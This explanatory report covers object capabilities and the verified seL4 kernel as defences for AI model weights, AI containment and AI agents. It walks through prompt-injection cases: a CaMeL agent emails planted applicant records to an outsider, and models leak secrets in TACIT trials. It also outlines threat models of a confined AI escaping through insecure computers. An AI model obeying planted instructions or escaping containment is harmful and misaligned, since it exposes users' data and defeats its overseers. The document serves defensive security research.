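# Securing AI systems and model weights with object capabilities and the verified seL4 kernel

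## What problem did the Foresight workshops raise, and what did they propose?

Object capabilities and verified kernels are techniques for building computers on which a flaw in one program does not give an attacker control of the rest of the machine. Capabilities date from the 1960s and the first verified kernel from 2009, but mainstream computers still make little use of either. They matter to AI safety because an AI model is a set of files on ordinary computers running ordinary software. Someone who finds a flaw in that software may be able to copy the model and run it elsewhere, or take over the machines it runs on. A capable enough model could also search for such flaws itself.

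Three people have pressed this point for years: Mark S. Miller, a designer of secure programming languages and chief scientist of the software company Agoric; Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit that backs early-stage technology; and Allison Duettmann, who led Foresight during the workshops. They want people to gradually replace today's systems instead of relying on repairs. In the new systems, each program would hold only specific, unforgeable permissions (capabilities), and everything would run on a kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness.

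*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief with a chatbot's weights and sufficient hardware can run a copy of the chatbot without any external filters its maker used.

A *kernel* is the core of an operating system and controls all access to memory, processor and devices. When a photo program asks to open a file, the kernel allows or refuses the request. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Suppose the guarantee is that one customer of a shared server cannot read another's files. The trusted computing base then includes the processor and the entire kernel, along with the network card's driver if it runs inside the kernel, but not the photo program. A *microkernel* is a kernel kept as small as possible, with drivers and file systems running as separate programs outside it. Small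 size alone does not guarantee security, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in commercial systems that already had microkernels.

*Formal verification* means a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, under stated assumptions. For a sorting routine, the specification might require that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A proof shows this for every possible list, not only the lists a tester tried. The seL4 microkernel was the first kernel with such a proof of its code, which the seL4 Foundation dates to 29 July 2009.

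### Why "insecurable"?

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann gave the earliest full statement of the argument in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, an undated paper whose references run to 2017. They argue that an AI that surpasses humans at every intellectual task could do anything today's attackers can do over a network, so a world that is safe against such an AI must already be safe against today's attackers. Locking the first such AI in a perfect virtual box would not help for long, because knowledge of how to build them would spread, other people would build their own, and some would release them. After that, the only limits on these systems would be the rules that other computers enforce, and that enforcement is only as good as the platform it runs on.

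Peterson and colleagues judged operating systems easier to attack than hardware, firmware or users. With a few exceptions, they wrote, the techniques needed to fix this have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, and they cited a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn on capabilities. But software worth trillions of dollars already rests on what they call "insecurable foundations". On a mainstream system, a program normally runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. A flaw anywhere in the program can therefore put everything that person can access at risk, and patching the flaw leaves the program's permissions unchanged.

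The claim that conventional operating systems are "insecurable" is an inference from how these systems distribute permissions and how patching has gone so far. Nobody has proved that such a system must stay exploitable however long its developers patch it.

Peterson and colleagues argue that the world still works despite this insecurity because attackers are scarce. Malware is easy to copy, but it takes a skilled person to find a new flaw and write the code to exploit it. States stockpile such flaws but mostly refrain from using them destructively. Peterson and colleagues imagined software that would remove the shortage by carrying its own flaw-finder and discovering new flaws while in contact with the target. They predicted that entrenched architectures would not survive such software, and that it would probably arrive before any AI that surpasses humans at every intellectual task. This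 claim has held up better than any of their others. In its 2025 call for security projects, the Foresight Institute was already treating AI-supported attacks as more than human-driven defence could keep up with.

They concluded from these premises that trustworthy computer security is a prerequisite for their other proposals on reducing risk. Duettmann has since called such security a necessary condition for AI safety, and one that the world does not currently meet. She argues that existing computers are too insecure for a confined AI to need a human accomplice, as it does in the familiar thought experiment where it bribes, blackmails or charms someone into releasing it. She also warns that a government might attack first if it believes a rival is about to build a world-dominating AI, even if that AI would not work. A cyberattack would be tempting because the victim would struggle to trace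 the source.

There are really two conditions here, of very different cost. One is that AI developers must be able to protect their weights and contain the models they test. That is hard to dispute, and a handful of companies could act on it. The other is that the world's infrastructure in general must withstand AI attackers, because somebody will eventually release one. This depends on a forecast about how AI spreads, and meeting it would mean replacing nearly everything. Peterson and colleagues had the second, larger condition in mind. The recommendation they called by far the most urgent did not concern AI laboratories at all: it was to rebuild the software of the US electric grid around capabilities. (They cited a Lloyd's estimate of up to $1 trillion in damage from an attack on the grid.)

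### Growing the new system inside the old one

Nobody will discard a few trillion dollars' worth of working software, so Peterson and colleagues propose a "genetic takeover". They borrow the phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the earliest life stored its hereditary information in clay minerals until nucleic acids, which had developed within that system, replaced them. A secure computing system would likewise start inside the insecure one. It would have to coexist and compete with old software while that software was still dominant. Once enough people used the secure system, the rest could begin to move to it, and the old system would become obsolete.

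They offer two precedents. The first is mainframe software, which once looked permanent because so much of it depended on a few kinds of machine. Personal computers grew alongside it, complementing it at first and eventually displacing it. The second is earthquake safety. A city full of dangerous buildings adopts a building code that requires owners to add reinforcement when they renovate, so its buildings get safer over the decades without the city having to demolish them all.

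These precedents had advantages that secure operating systems have so far lacked. People bought personal computers for reasons unrelated to safety, and owners reinforce buildings because the law makes them. Peterson and colleagues explain why the market does not supply secure operating systems. Attackers concentrate on big targets, so a young company can neglect security and spend its money on the product. It also avoids hiring trouble by sticking to methods that every programmer knows. By the time it is big enough to attract attacks, it can afford to manage its security problems without fixing them.

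When the paper was written, several projects already linked existing systems with capability-based security. Capsicum added capabilities to Unix, CHERI added them to processors, other developers had made Linux run on top of seL4, and Miller was working on a secure form of JavaScript. According to the paper, none was widely used in industry, and funding was low.

Peterson and colleagues doubt that a disaster would persuade organisations to change their approach to security. After a major breach, they expect frightened organisations to put even more effort into the methods they already use, because those count as best practice. Anything that might work would look too experimental for an emergency. Elsewhere in the same paper they are more hopeful, suggesting that automated attacks could make insecure products unable to survive for long. But they concede that the same attacks might destroy so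 much software that an orderly transition becomes difficult. These two expectations are hard to reconcile, because if breaches push people towards the wrong remedy, attacks will favour secure systems only where they destroy the insecure ones outright.

The three later found that cryptocurrencies are one place where this does seem to happen. A flawed system can lose its users' money at once, and nobody refunds them. That partly explains who was invited to the workshops.

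### What the workshops produced

Foresight held the 2022 workshop in San Francisco on 4 and 5 October, with Miller as chair. Its topics came from *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight book on securing cooperation between humans and AI. In *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, Duettmann and King list many blockchain developers among the participants, along with some staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gernot Heiser, whose affiliation they give only as seL4. The listed speakers include Miller but not Heiser. Miller summarized the argument that the infrastructure through which people cooperate has extremely bad security, that human effort still limits how far attackers exploit it, and that AI is already changing that limit.

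Seven projects came out of the meeting, on subjects from group decisions to academic incentives. The one that took up Miller's theme, with Miller and Duettmann on the team, proposed a prize. The team called existing infrastructure insecurable and wrote that "The entire problem is too large to tackle." Instead, they proposed to reward interface design that makes the secure way of doing something the easy way. They asked for $10,000 a year for five years, plus $5,000 for administration, travel, publicity and a physical award. They would consider the prize a success if widely used systems later adopted the winners' designs.

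The next meeting was held at the Internet Archive on 10 and 11 July 2023. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023), the report on that meeting, mentions object capabilities by name. In a fireside chat, Miller presented them as an example of technology that could support secure, decentralised dealings among AI systems. The three winning projects were on other topics. One would map arguments automatically from text, podcasts and video, another would build personal AI assistants that respect privacy, and the third would study how to prevent AI systems from colluding against people. Among the remaining projects, the closest to computer security was a design for more robust digital identities, which concerns who is logging in rather than the operating system.

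The 2024 meeting, on 14 and 15 May, dealt more directly with threats to AI companies. Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, spoke about limiting how much data can leave a computing cluster. Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI:Cryptography, Security, and Multipolar Scenarios Workshop* (2024) describes a working group of Warr and six others called "Differential Cyber Defense". The group wanted a research organisation to forecast how well cyber defences will hold up as AI advances, and AI tools to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software.

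This is faster patching, which is close to the opposite of what Miller and his co-authors recommend, but it isn't obviously wrong. If AI tools can repair common software before attackers get to it, calling that software "insecurable" is less justified. But if every repaired program still runs with its user's full permissions, an attacker who finds a single missed flaw can do as much damage as before.

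None of the three reports lists a project to build AI infrastructure on seL4 or any other capability system. The proposal appears in the paper, the book, and what its authors have written and said since. Foresight returned to seL4 in July 2026, when Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney gave a talk at its Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop. Trustworthy Systems, a research group at the university, lists the talk's title as "Introduction to seL4".

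### The prize and the grants

The prize exists and is named after Norm Hardy, who identified the "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing permissions it legitimately holds. According to the Foresight Institute (2024), Hardy's main contribution was KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system that ran on commodity hardware.

Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize* page names winners for three years:

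| Year | Winners |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Covid Watch |
| 2024 | Serge Egelman, Alisa Frik, Conor Gilsenan, Eyal Peer |
| 2025 | Pardis Emami-Naeini, Lorrie Faith Cranor, Yuvraj Agarwal |

The 2024 press release calls that year's award the first, which conflicts with the 2023 entry. The 2025 winners designed a layered label that shows buyers of smart-home devices how a product handles updates, authentication and data. Their work influenced the US Cyber Trust Mark, a labelling scheme for connected devices. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI* page gave 31 July 2026 as the deadline for the next round.

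A good label helps people choose among the devices on sale, but it doesn't change the software inside them. Foresight acknowledges on the prize's page that "no user interface can make an insecure system secure." It intended the prize to prepare users for secure foundations that others would have to build.

Foresight's research grants might have paid for those foundations. The programme began in 2023 with a plan to give out about $1 million a year across three areas, one of which was computer security and cryptography. A later call, with funding of about $5 million a year, came closest to Miller's programme. In it, the Foresight Institute asked for "provably secure architectures" and for AI tools that formally verify critical systems. In June 2026 the successor programme, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, still had "AI for Security" as its first focus area, with about $3 million a year across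 all areas. The calls that closed on 31 October 2026 cover locally owned computing hardware, coordination and accountability, and AI-driven science, with no separate security heading.

It is hard to establish whether any of this money went to seL4 or to capabilities. By November 2026, Foresight Institute's grants page listed Gernot Heiser, a leading figure behind seL4, and Mark Miller, a leading figure behind object capabilities, as people it had previously funded, but gave no project title, sum or date for either. Foresight's lists from November 2025 and June 2026 include neither man. That does not show that their grants came later, because the same lists omit Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, whom Foresight had already presented as a grantee in 2024.

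## How do object capabilities limit the damage a program can do?

A program that sorts the lines of a text file only needs to read one file and write another. On a mainstream system it has all its user's permissions, so it can also delete every file that user owns.

This follows from the way such systems record permissions. Each file has an access control list, which says which user accounts may read or change it. To open guests.txt, the sorting program passes the kernel the file's name, a string of characters. The kernel looks up the account the program runs under and checks it against the list. If the program asks to delete taxes.txt, the kernel checks the same account and allows that too. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this *ambient authority*: the program uses a permission without having to select it.

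On a capability system, the user's command would give the sorting program two capabilities, one to read guests.txt and one to write the sorted copy. Each capability both names a file and gives the right to use it. The program has no other way to refer to files, so it cannot form a request to delete taxes.txt. A bug or a malicious author can still ruin the sorted list, but can do no other damage. Giving each program only the access its current task needs is called *least authority*.

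Miller and colleagues consider Unix file descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities. When a user redirects a file into a program, the command shell opens the file and passes the program a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. But the program also keeps its user's ambient authority, so passing it a single file descriptor does not limit the damage it can do.

An administrator could also give the sorting program its own account. That helps, but the program needs guests.txt today and a different file tomorrow, so somebody would have to edit the access lists each time. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) argues that security works badly as a separate job because nobody knows the least authority a task needs until a user or a program makes a request.

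### The confused deputy

Programs that need access their users lack can go wrong in a subtler way. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. To collect statistics on which language features people used, the company let the compiler write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records.

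Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write there. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The obvious fixes fail. If the compiler refused file names in its own directory, it would block some users who have legitimate reasons to write there. If it refused the billing file by name, somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to state whether it was using its own permission or the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two options. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

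The problem was that the customer supplied the file's name, Tymshare supplied the permission, and the operating system combined them. A capability both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. In a capability system, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability to the statistics file, and the customer would give it a capability to the file that should receive the debugging output. A customer without a capability to the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, even if they knew the file's name.

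This removes the version of the problem in which an outsider names something they have no right to use, but a program can still misuse the capabilities it holds. For example, a badly written compiler with both capabilities could write the debugging output to the statistics file.

Hardy had expected capabilities to take up a lot of storage. In practice, he reported, his company's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. (He was a senior architect at the firm behind KeyKOS, so he was hardly neutral.)

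### Where a capability can come from

These limits depend on strict rules for how a program obtains capabilities. Its creator can supply some at the start, it gets one to anything it creates, and it must receive any others from another holder. It cannot guess a capability or construct one from a file's name. seL4 applies rules of this kind in the kernel.

To give program B access to file C, program A must hold capabilities to both B and C, because messages travel only along capabilities. A transfer therefore cannot connect two groups of programs that had no connection before. This makes *confinement* possible, which means running a program so that it can reach nothing outside itself except what it was explicitly given. If the sorting program starts with access to only its two files, it cannot send the guest list to a stranger.

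For about twenty years, many researchers believed that capability systems could not stop programs from leaking secrets, mainly because of a 1984 argument by W. E. Boebert. He imagined a system with a secret level and a public level, where secret programs may read public memory but must never write to it. A public program has a capability to write to public memory, and it stores that capability there as if it were data. A secret program then reads the capability and can use it to copy secrets into public memory.

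Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works if a program can put a capability anywhere it can put data. Nearly all capability systems prevent that. The kernel or the language keeps capabilities separate from data and requires a different permission to read each. The secret program gets permission to read public data but not public capabilities, so the attack fails at its last step. Boebert's result does hold for systems where a capability is only a secret string of bits that anyone can copy.

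The other standard objection, that nobody can take a capability back, is true, but a system can make access revocable by handing out a capability to an intermediary instead. Suppose the user wants the sorting program to have guests.txt for one minute. The shell creates a forwarder, a small object that passes each request on to the file, and gives the sorting program a capability to the forwarder alone. After a minute, the shell switches the forwarder off. The sorting program still holds its capability but can no longer use it to reach the file. Any program that received a copy of the capability from the sorting program loses access at the same moment, although nobody can take back what the programs have already read. D. D. Redell described this method in 1974.

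Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that experts went on believing revocation was impossible because they analyzed only which program holds access to what. A diagram of that access shows a path from the sorting program to the file through the forwarder. It doesn't show how the forwarder behaves, which determines whether the path works.

### Counting the exposure

The belief that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent relies on the same kind of diagram, which leaves out the rules for how access may change. The diagram is a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, marked wherever a program has access. Access control lists store the table by column and capabilities store it by row, so both record the same access at any one moment. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, has since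 proved, for a formal model of programming languages, that the two are fundamentally different.

The table can still be used to count the files each program can reach. Ten programs that can each reach 100 files make 1,000 program-file pairs. If each program gets only the two files it needs, 20 pairs remain, and an attacker who subverts one program reaches 2 files instead of 100. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of subverting any given program. The expected number of exposed pairs then falls from 10 to 0.2. Testing and formal proofs reduce the chance of subversion, and halving it would halve both expected numbers. However, the count treats all files alike, so it may overstate the benefit if one of the two files a program can still reach is the customer database.

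Miller, Peterson and Duettmann argue that the gain multiplies when developers repeat this at finer scales. Once the sorting program can access only two files, developers can restrict its parts too, so that the routine that compares two lines has access to no files. In their illustration, each level removes one ninth of the exposure, so five levels leave (8/9)⁵, or about 55%. They name six scales at which people compose software, from single functions to whole services. Six levels leave 49%, and getting below 10% would take twenty.

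At that rate, repetition achieves much less than the single cut from 1,000 pairs to 20, which removed 98%. The reductions do multiply, but the total depends on how much each level removes, and they say that their picture is qualitative and that they cannot measure the quantities in it. They also concede that old software inside a confinement box remains as exposed as before to anything else in the box. If a tenth of the exposure is in such boxes, no amount of work elsewhere can bring the total below a tenth of the original.

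### From E to JavaScript, Unix and processors

Miller and others designed E, a programming language in which ordinary references between objects serve as capabilities. E is central to Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), which starts from the observation that separately written programs can interfere with each other destructively when combined. Miller treats this as one problem, whether the interference comes from a bug or an attack.

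When a user picked a file in the "open" dialogue of CapDesk, a desktop written in E, the desktop gave the application a capability to that file, so the user faced no separate security question. Miller called CapDesk a "virus-safe desktop" in *A dissertation on the rationale*, his announcement of the thesis. The DarpaBrowser, a web browser that ran on CapDesk, confined its own page-drawing component as if it were hostile. DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a security review of E, CapDesk and the browser, for which David Wagner and Dean Tribble analysed the browser's architecture.

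E never became a mainstream language. In 2007 Douglas Crockford persuaded Miller to join the committee that sets the JavaScript standard, and Miller's work there led to Secure ECMAScript, now called Hardened JavaScript. It locks JavaScript's built-in objects so that one piece of code cannot tamper with the ones another piece uses. Each piece starts with only the references its loader supplies. Much existing JavaScript still runs in it. Agoric has used it for programs on its blockchain, and the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask has used it to isolate plug-ins written by outside developers.

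Converting an existing program to a traditional capability language usually means restructuring all of it. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that the main program in such a language receives every capability and must pass each one down, function by function, to the code that needs it.

Capsicum is a less demanding approach that adds a mode to Unix in which a program keeps the file descriptors it already holds but can no longer open anything by name. The sorting program would open its two files, enter this mode, and only then start reading lines that might exploit a bug in it.

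CHERI puts capabilities into the processor. A conventional pointer is a memory address, and a buggy program can use it to reach memory it was not meant to touch. A CHERI pointer is a capability that also carries the bounds of the memory it covers, and the processor checks those bounds at each use. Code can shrink a capability but cannot enlarge it. A hidden one-bit tag marks genuine capabilities, and the hardware clears the tag when ordinary data overwrites the capability.

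Arm built a prototype processor, Morello, around the CHERI design. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, CHERI's developers describe their machine-checked proof that software cannot add to the capabilities within its reach, except where the design deliberately transfers control to another part of the system. The main proof took about 24 person-months and exposed three errors in the specification that would have broken the guarantee. Arm corrected them before it made the chip. The proof covers the instruction set, but not the hardware that implements it or information leaks through the timing of operations. When they wrote, around 2022, universities and companies were still evaluating Morello, which came as a development board.

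### Capabilities for AI agents

An AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It serves a user, often holds permissions that the user lacks, and reads text written by strangers. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does and provides them. Strangers can also exploit an agent through *indirect prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

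*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, the best-known capability design against prompt injection. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) attributes CaMeL to Google DeepMind. Suppose a user asks the system to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. A privileged model receives the request but not the notes, and writes a short program to find the notes, summarise them and send the summary. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. Instructions hidden in the notes can distort the summary but cannot add a step to the program.

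They might still alter a value the program uses, such as an address it takes from the notes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL guards against this with a custom interpreter, which records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

AgentDojo is a benchmark of injection attacks on agents that handle banking, office work, chat and travel. In figures that Odersky and colleagues reproduce, one of 963 attacks succeeded against CaMeL when it used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and none succeeded when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of the legitimate tasks, depending on the domain. With Gemini, it completed about half in three domains and 1.4% in travel.

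CaMeL uses "capability" to mean a tag on data that records a value's origin and who may read it. The interpreter consults these tags when it applies the policy, so they control where information may go, but holding a tagged value gives a program no power to do anything. In Miller's sense, a capability belongs to the code that holds it and controls what that code can touch, because holding it is what gives the code permission. The difference matters for a program that legitimately holds both a secret file and a network connection, because the basic object-capability rules don't stop it from sending the file over the connection.

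Odersky and colleagues close that gap with object capabilities in their system, TACIT. The agent submits short Scala programs, and a compiler rejects any program that would use a capability its declared type does not include. TACIT puts the contents of secret files in a sealed wrapper. The agent's code can transform those contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, so the functions cannot write to a file or send anything. In 131 trials per model, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked a secret when the wrapper was used. Without it, Sonnet leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11.

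Odersky's group designed that test around the property TACIT guarantees. They describe TACIT's usefulness on AgentDojo as comparable to CaMeL's. That is generous for the results with o4-mini-high, where TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL completed 81%. With Gemini, TACIT did far better than CaMeL on the travel tasks.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three CaMeL agents without security policies and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, in which the researchers had planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the records as data, but pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user and sent the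 email.

The notification agent had the authority to email any address, but its task required only sending one Slack message to Julie. If it had held only a capability to send that message, it could not have carried out the planted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem differently, by separating instructions from data in the messages between agents. Across five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with this separation.

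It is less clear from the same experiment whether the strongest models need this protection. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, and on a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, using individual CaMeL agents lowered the two strongest models' task success by an average of 13.4 percentage points. But the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to their target, and the researchers cite large-scale testing in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model. A model that has resisted past attacks may also fail against the next one, which is the main reason to put the limit outside the model.

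Other designs use more of the older ideas. In *LACUNA* (2026), model-written code can act only through the capabilities available at the point in the program where it is inserted. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies revocation to coding agents. Its system grants access to a file for one subtask and withdraws it when, for example, the tests pass. The system rejected all ten attempts to use withdrawn access, while an otherwise identical system without revocation allowed all ten.

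*AgentCap* (November 2026) lets agents pass on permissions as signed records, which a gateway outside the model checks. Each transfer can reduce a permission's lifetime or budget but cannot increase either. Agents can copy signed records because they are data, so Boebert's objection would apply if holding a record were enough to use it. AgentCap therefore ties each record to one session and to the chain of agents that received it.

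### Access rightly granted

None of these systems can detect whether a program uses its access well. The sorting program can put the guests in the wrong order or write an empty file. An agent that needs to issue refunds can issue them to the wrong people. Least authority limits such harm less when the task requires broad access, as with a backup program that has to read everything. Santos-Grueiro makes the same point about his own guarantees, which hold relative to a written contract for each task. If the contract grants too much access, the system allows the program to use it.

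Phishing can also trick people into giving away capabilities, as it does with passwords. If a caller persuades a CapDesk user to open the wrong file, the user has granted access to it. Asking users for confirmation is a weak remedy because, as Odersky and colleagues note, users who face many such requests tend to ignore them.

Access control lists have an advantage after the damage is done, as Miller and his Foresight co-authors acknowledge. A system built on identities is better at identifying who misused a permission and blocking them, whereas a plain capability works for whoever holds it. Miller and his co-authors propose adding a record of responsibility to capabilities, which would help to find the culprit but would not undo a refund or recall a stolen file.

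## What has been proved about seL4, and what do the proofs leave out?

Capabilities limit a program only if the kernel enforces them correctly. If the sorting program can exploit a serious bug in the kernel, it may reach any file on the machine, however few capabilities it holds. Mainstream kernels have many such bugs. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote a working exploit for each, at roughly $1,280 per flaw. The developers of seL4 set out to prove that their kernel has no such flaws.

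### From specification to machine code

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The *abstract specification* defines what the kernel does in response to each request. For example, a program cannot make the kernel stop another program unless it holds a capability to that program. Programmers wrote the C code, which is about 10,000 lines long. The compiler turns the C code into the binary, which the processor runs.

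The central proof, called *functional correctness*, shows that the C code *refines* the specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the code can do, in any state and after any sequence of requests. Anyone can therefore learn how the kernel behaves from the specification, without reading the code. The proof also rules out classes of bugs that attackers rely on. For example, the code cannot have a buffer overflow, which writes data past the end of the space set aside for it, because the specification contains no such step.

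People wrote most of this proof by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step. In their original report, Heiser and his co-authors assumed that the compiler was correct, which was a big assumption because the compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The team later dropped this assumption for some processors by using automatic tools to prove that the binary behaves as the C code should.

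The first proof took 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines for each line of code. The script has since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser puts the effort for the first proof at 11 person-years, excluding the reusable tools that the team had to build. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the more familiar figure of about 20 person-years, which includes those tools. Effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work, which is a strong reason to keep the kernel small.

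### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification allows something it shouldn't. The developers therefore proved further theorems about the specification, and these carry over to the code.

Suppose a drone runs two programs on seL4, one that handles the camera and one that holds cryptographic keys. *Integrity* means the camera program cannot change the key program's data unless the system's access policy explicitly allows it. *Confidentiality* means it cannot learn the keys, or anything else about the key program, without permission. *Availability* means it cannot deprive the key program of its resources. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers in Communications of the ACM, describes a related theorem guaranteeing that the camera program will never gain more access than the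 policy predicts, whatever either program does later.

Availability on seL4 depends on how the kernel manages memory and processor time. Most kernels set aside memory for their own records, and a program can use it up by making many requests. On seL4, each program has to supply that memory from its own share. A newer version of the kernel can also limit a program's processor time, for example by holding a network driver to 2 microseconds in every 10. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, announced in June that it had proved this version's C code correct on RISC-V processors. The same proof for 64-bit Arm is under way.

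The confidentiality theorem has the most conditions. It holds only between groups of programs that the kernel runs in separate time slots. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where the team then worked, list further restrictions on the original theorem. Devices could not access memory directly or send interrupts to the processor, and the channels between groups had to stay fixed.

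### Which processors have which proofs

Each proof applies to particular processors and build settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with Proofcraft's later announcements.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Binary matches C code | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | not listed | yes | yes, since August 2026 |
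| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | not listed | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | not listed | not listed | not listed |

Extending the proof to 64-bit Arm required new techniques. That version of seL4 supports virtual machines and floating-point arithmetic, and both keep data in processor registers. One program's data can remain there after the kernel switches to another program, so the proof had to show that this data doesn't leak.

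On 64-bit x86, the architecture of most servers, the correctness proof does not cover the processor's virtualisation features. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a flaw in the code for those features that let a program crash the kernel. Every version from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 had this flaw. A system sold as "built on seL4" may use a kernel to which few of these proofs apply.

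### The helicopter

The best-known practical test of seL4 came from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In 2013, penetration testers hired by DARPA attacked the Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous Boeing helicopter that can carry a pilot. They gained enough control to crash it or divert it anywhere they liked.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The software had been one large Linux application. They moved it into a virtual machine on seL4, split it into isolated parts, and rewrote critical parts such as cryptography in a language that prevents common memory errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine, and the engineers expected that Linux system to have vulnerabilities.

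In February 2017 the helicopter came under attack in flight over Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. The attackers had all the code and documentation and access to all its external communications. The project also gave them full administrative control inside the camera's virtual machine, to simulate an earlier break-in. The attacks came from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems, but the attackers could not break out of the camera's virtual machine or interfere with the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

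Miller, Peterson and Duettmann have written that seL4 withstood an attack "that no other software has withstood". Skilled attackers did start from a strong position inside the machine and fail to get out, but the exercise does not support the comparison with other software. The only other target was the original helicopter, whose designers had built it for safety rather than security, and nobody gave the same attackers the same access to a competing kernel. The result also depended on more than seL4, because the kernel confined the camera software but the camera could still send false data, which another program had to check before using.

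Heiser adds a second test, from the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021, where DARPA invited people to steal a drone and nobody managed to compromise its seL4-based system. A contest like this shows that the people who tried couldn't break in within the time they had. A proof also covers attacks nobody thought of trying, but only if its assumptions hold.

### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the code that relies on assumptions about hardware. This is the developers' own record, but it is what one would expect if the proofs work, and it suggests that an attacker should look for flaws in the unverified code.

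Some of the assumptions concern code inside the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and the handling of caches, the small fast memories inside a processor. In July 2026, the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* fixed a possible kernel crash in cache handling on 32-bit Arm, the processor architecture with the fullest set of proofs. Four months earlier, Heiser had written that verification rules out kernel crashes. This is true only under the proof's assumptions, which he lists elsewhere in the same article.

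The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code, because it assumes that the kernel is already in memory and in a consistent state. Firmware runs even earlier, so the proof doesn't cover it either. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) include a proposal by Daniel Schwyn, of the cloud company Neutrality, to move decisions about memory and other resources from the kernel's boot code to a separate program, which would pass the results to the kernel. This would make it easier to specify the state in which the verified kernel must start, but it would not verify the boot process.

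The system builder is responsible for configuration, because the theorems establish what follows from an access policy, not whether the policy is a good one. A system the size of the helicopter's mission computer contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. That is too many to set up by hand, so tools generate them from a short description of the programs and the channels between them. On 32-bit Arm, the proofs also cover the program that sets up this configuration at start-up. Proofcraft has begun the equivalent work for 64-bit Arm.

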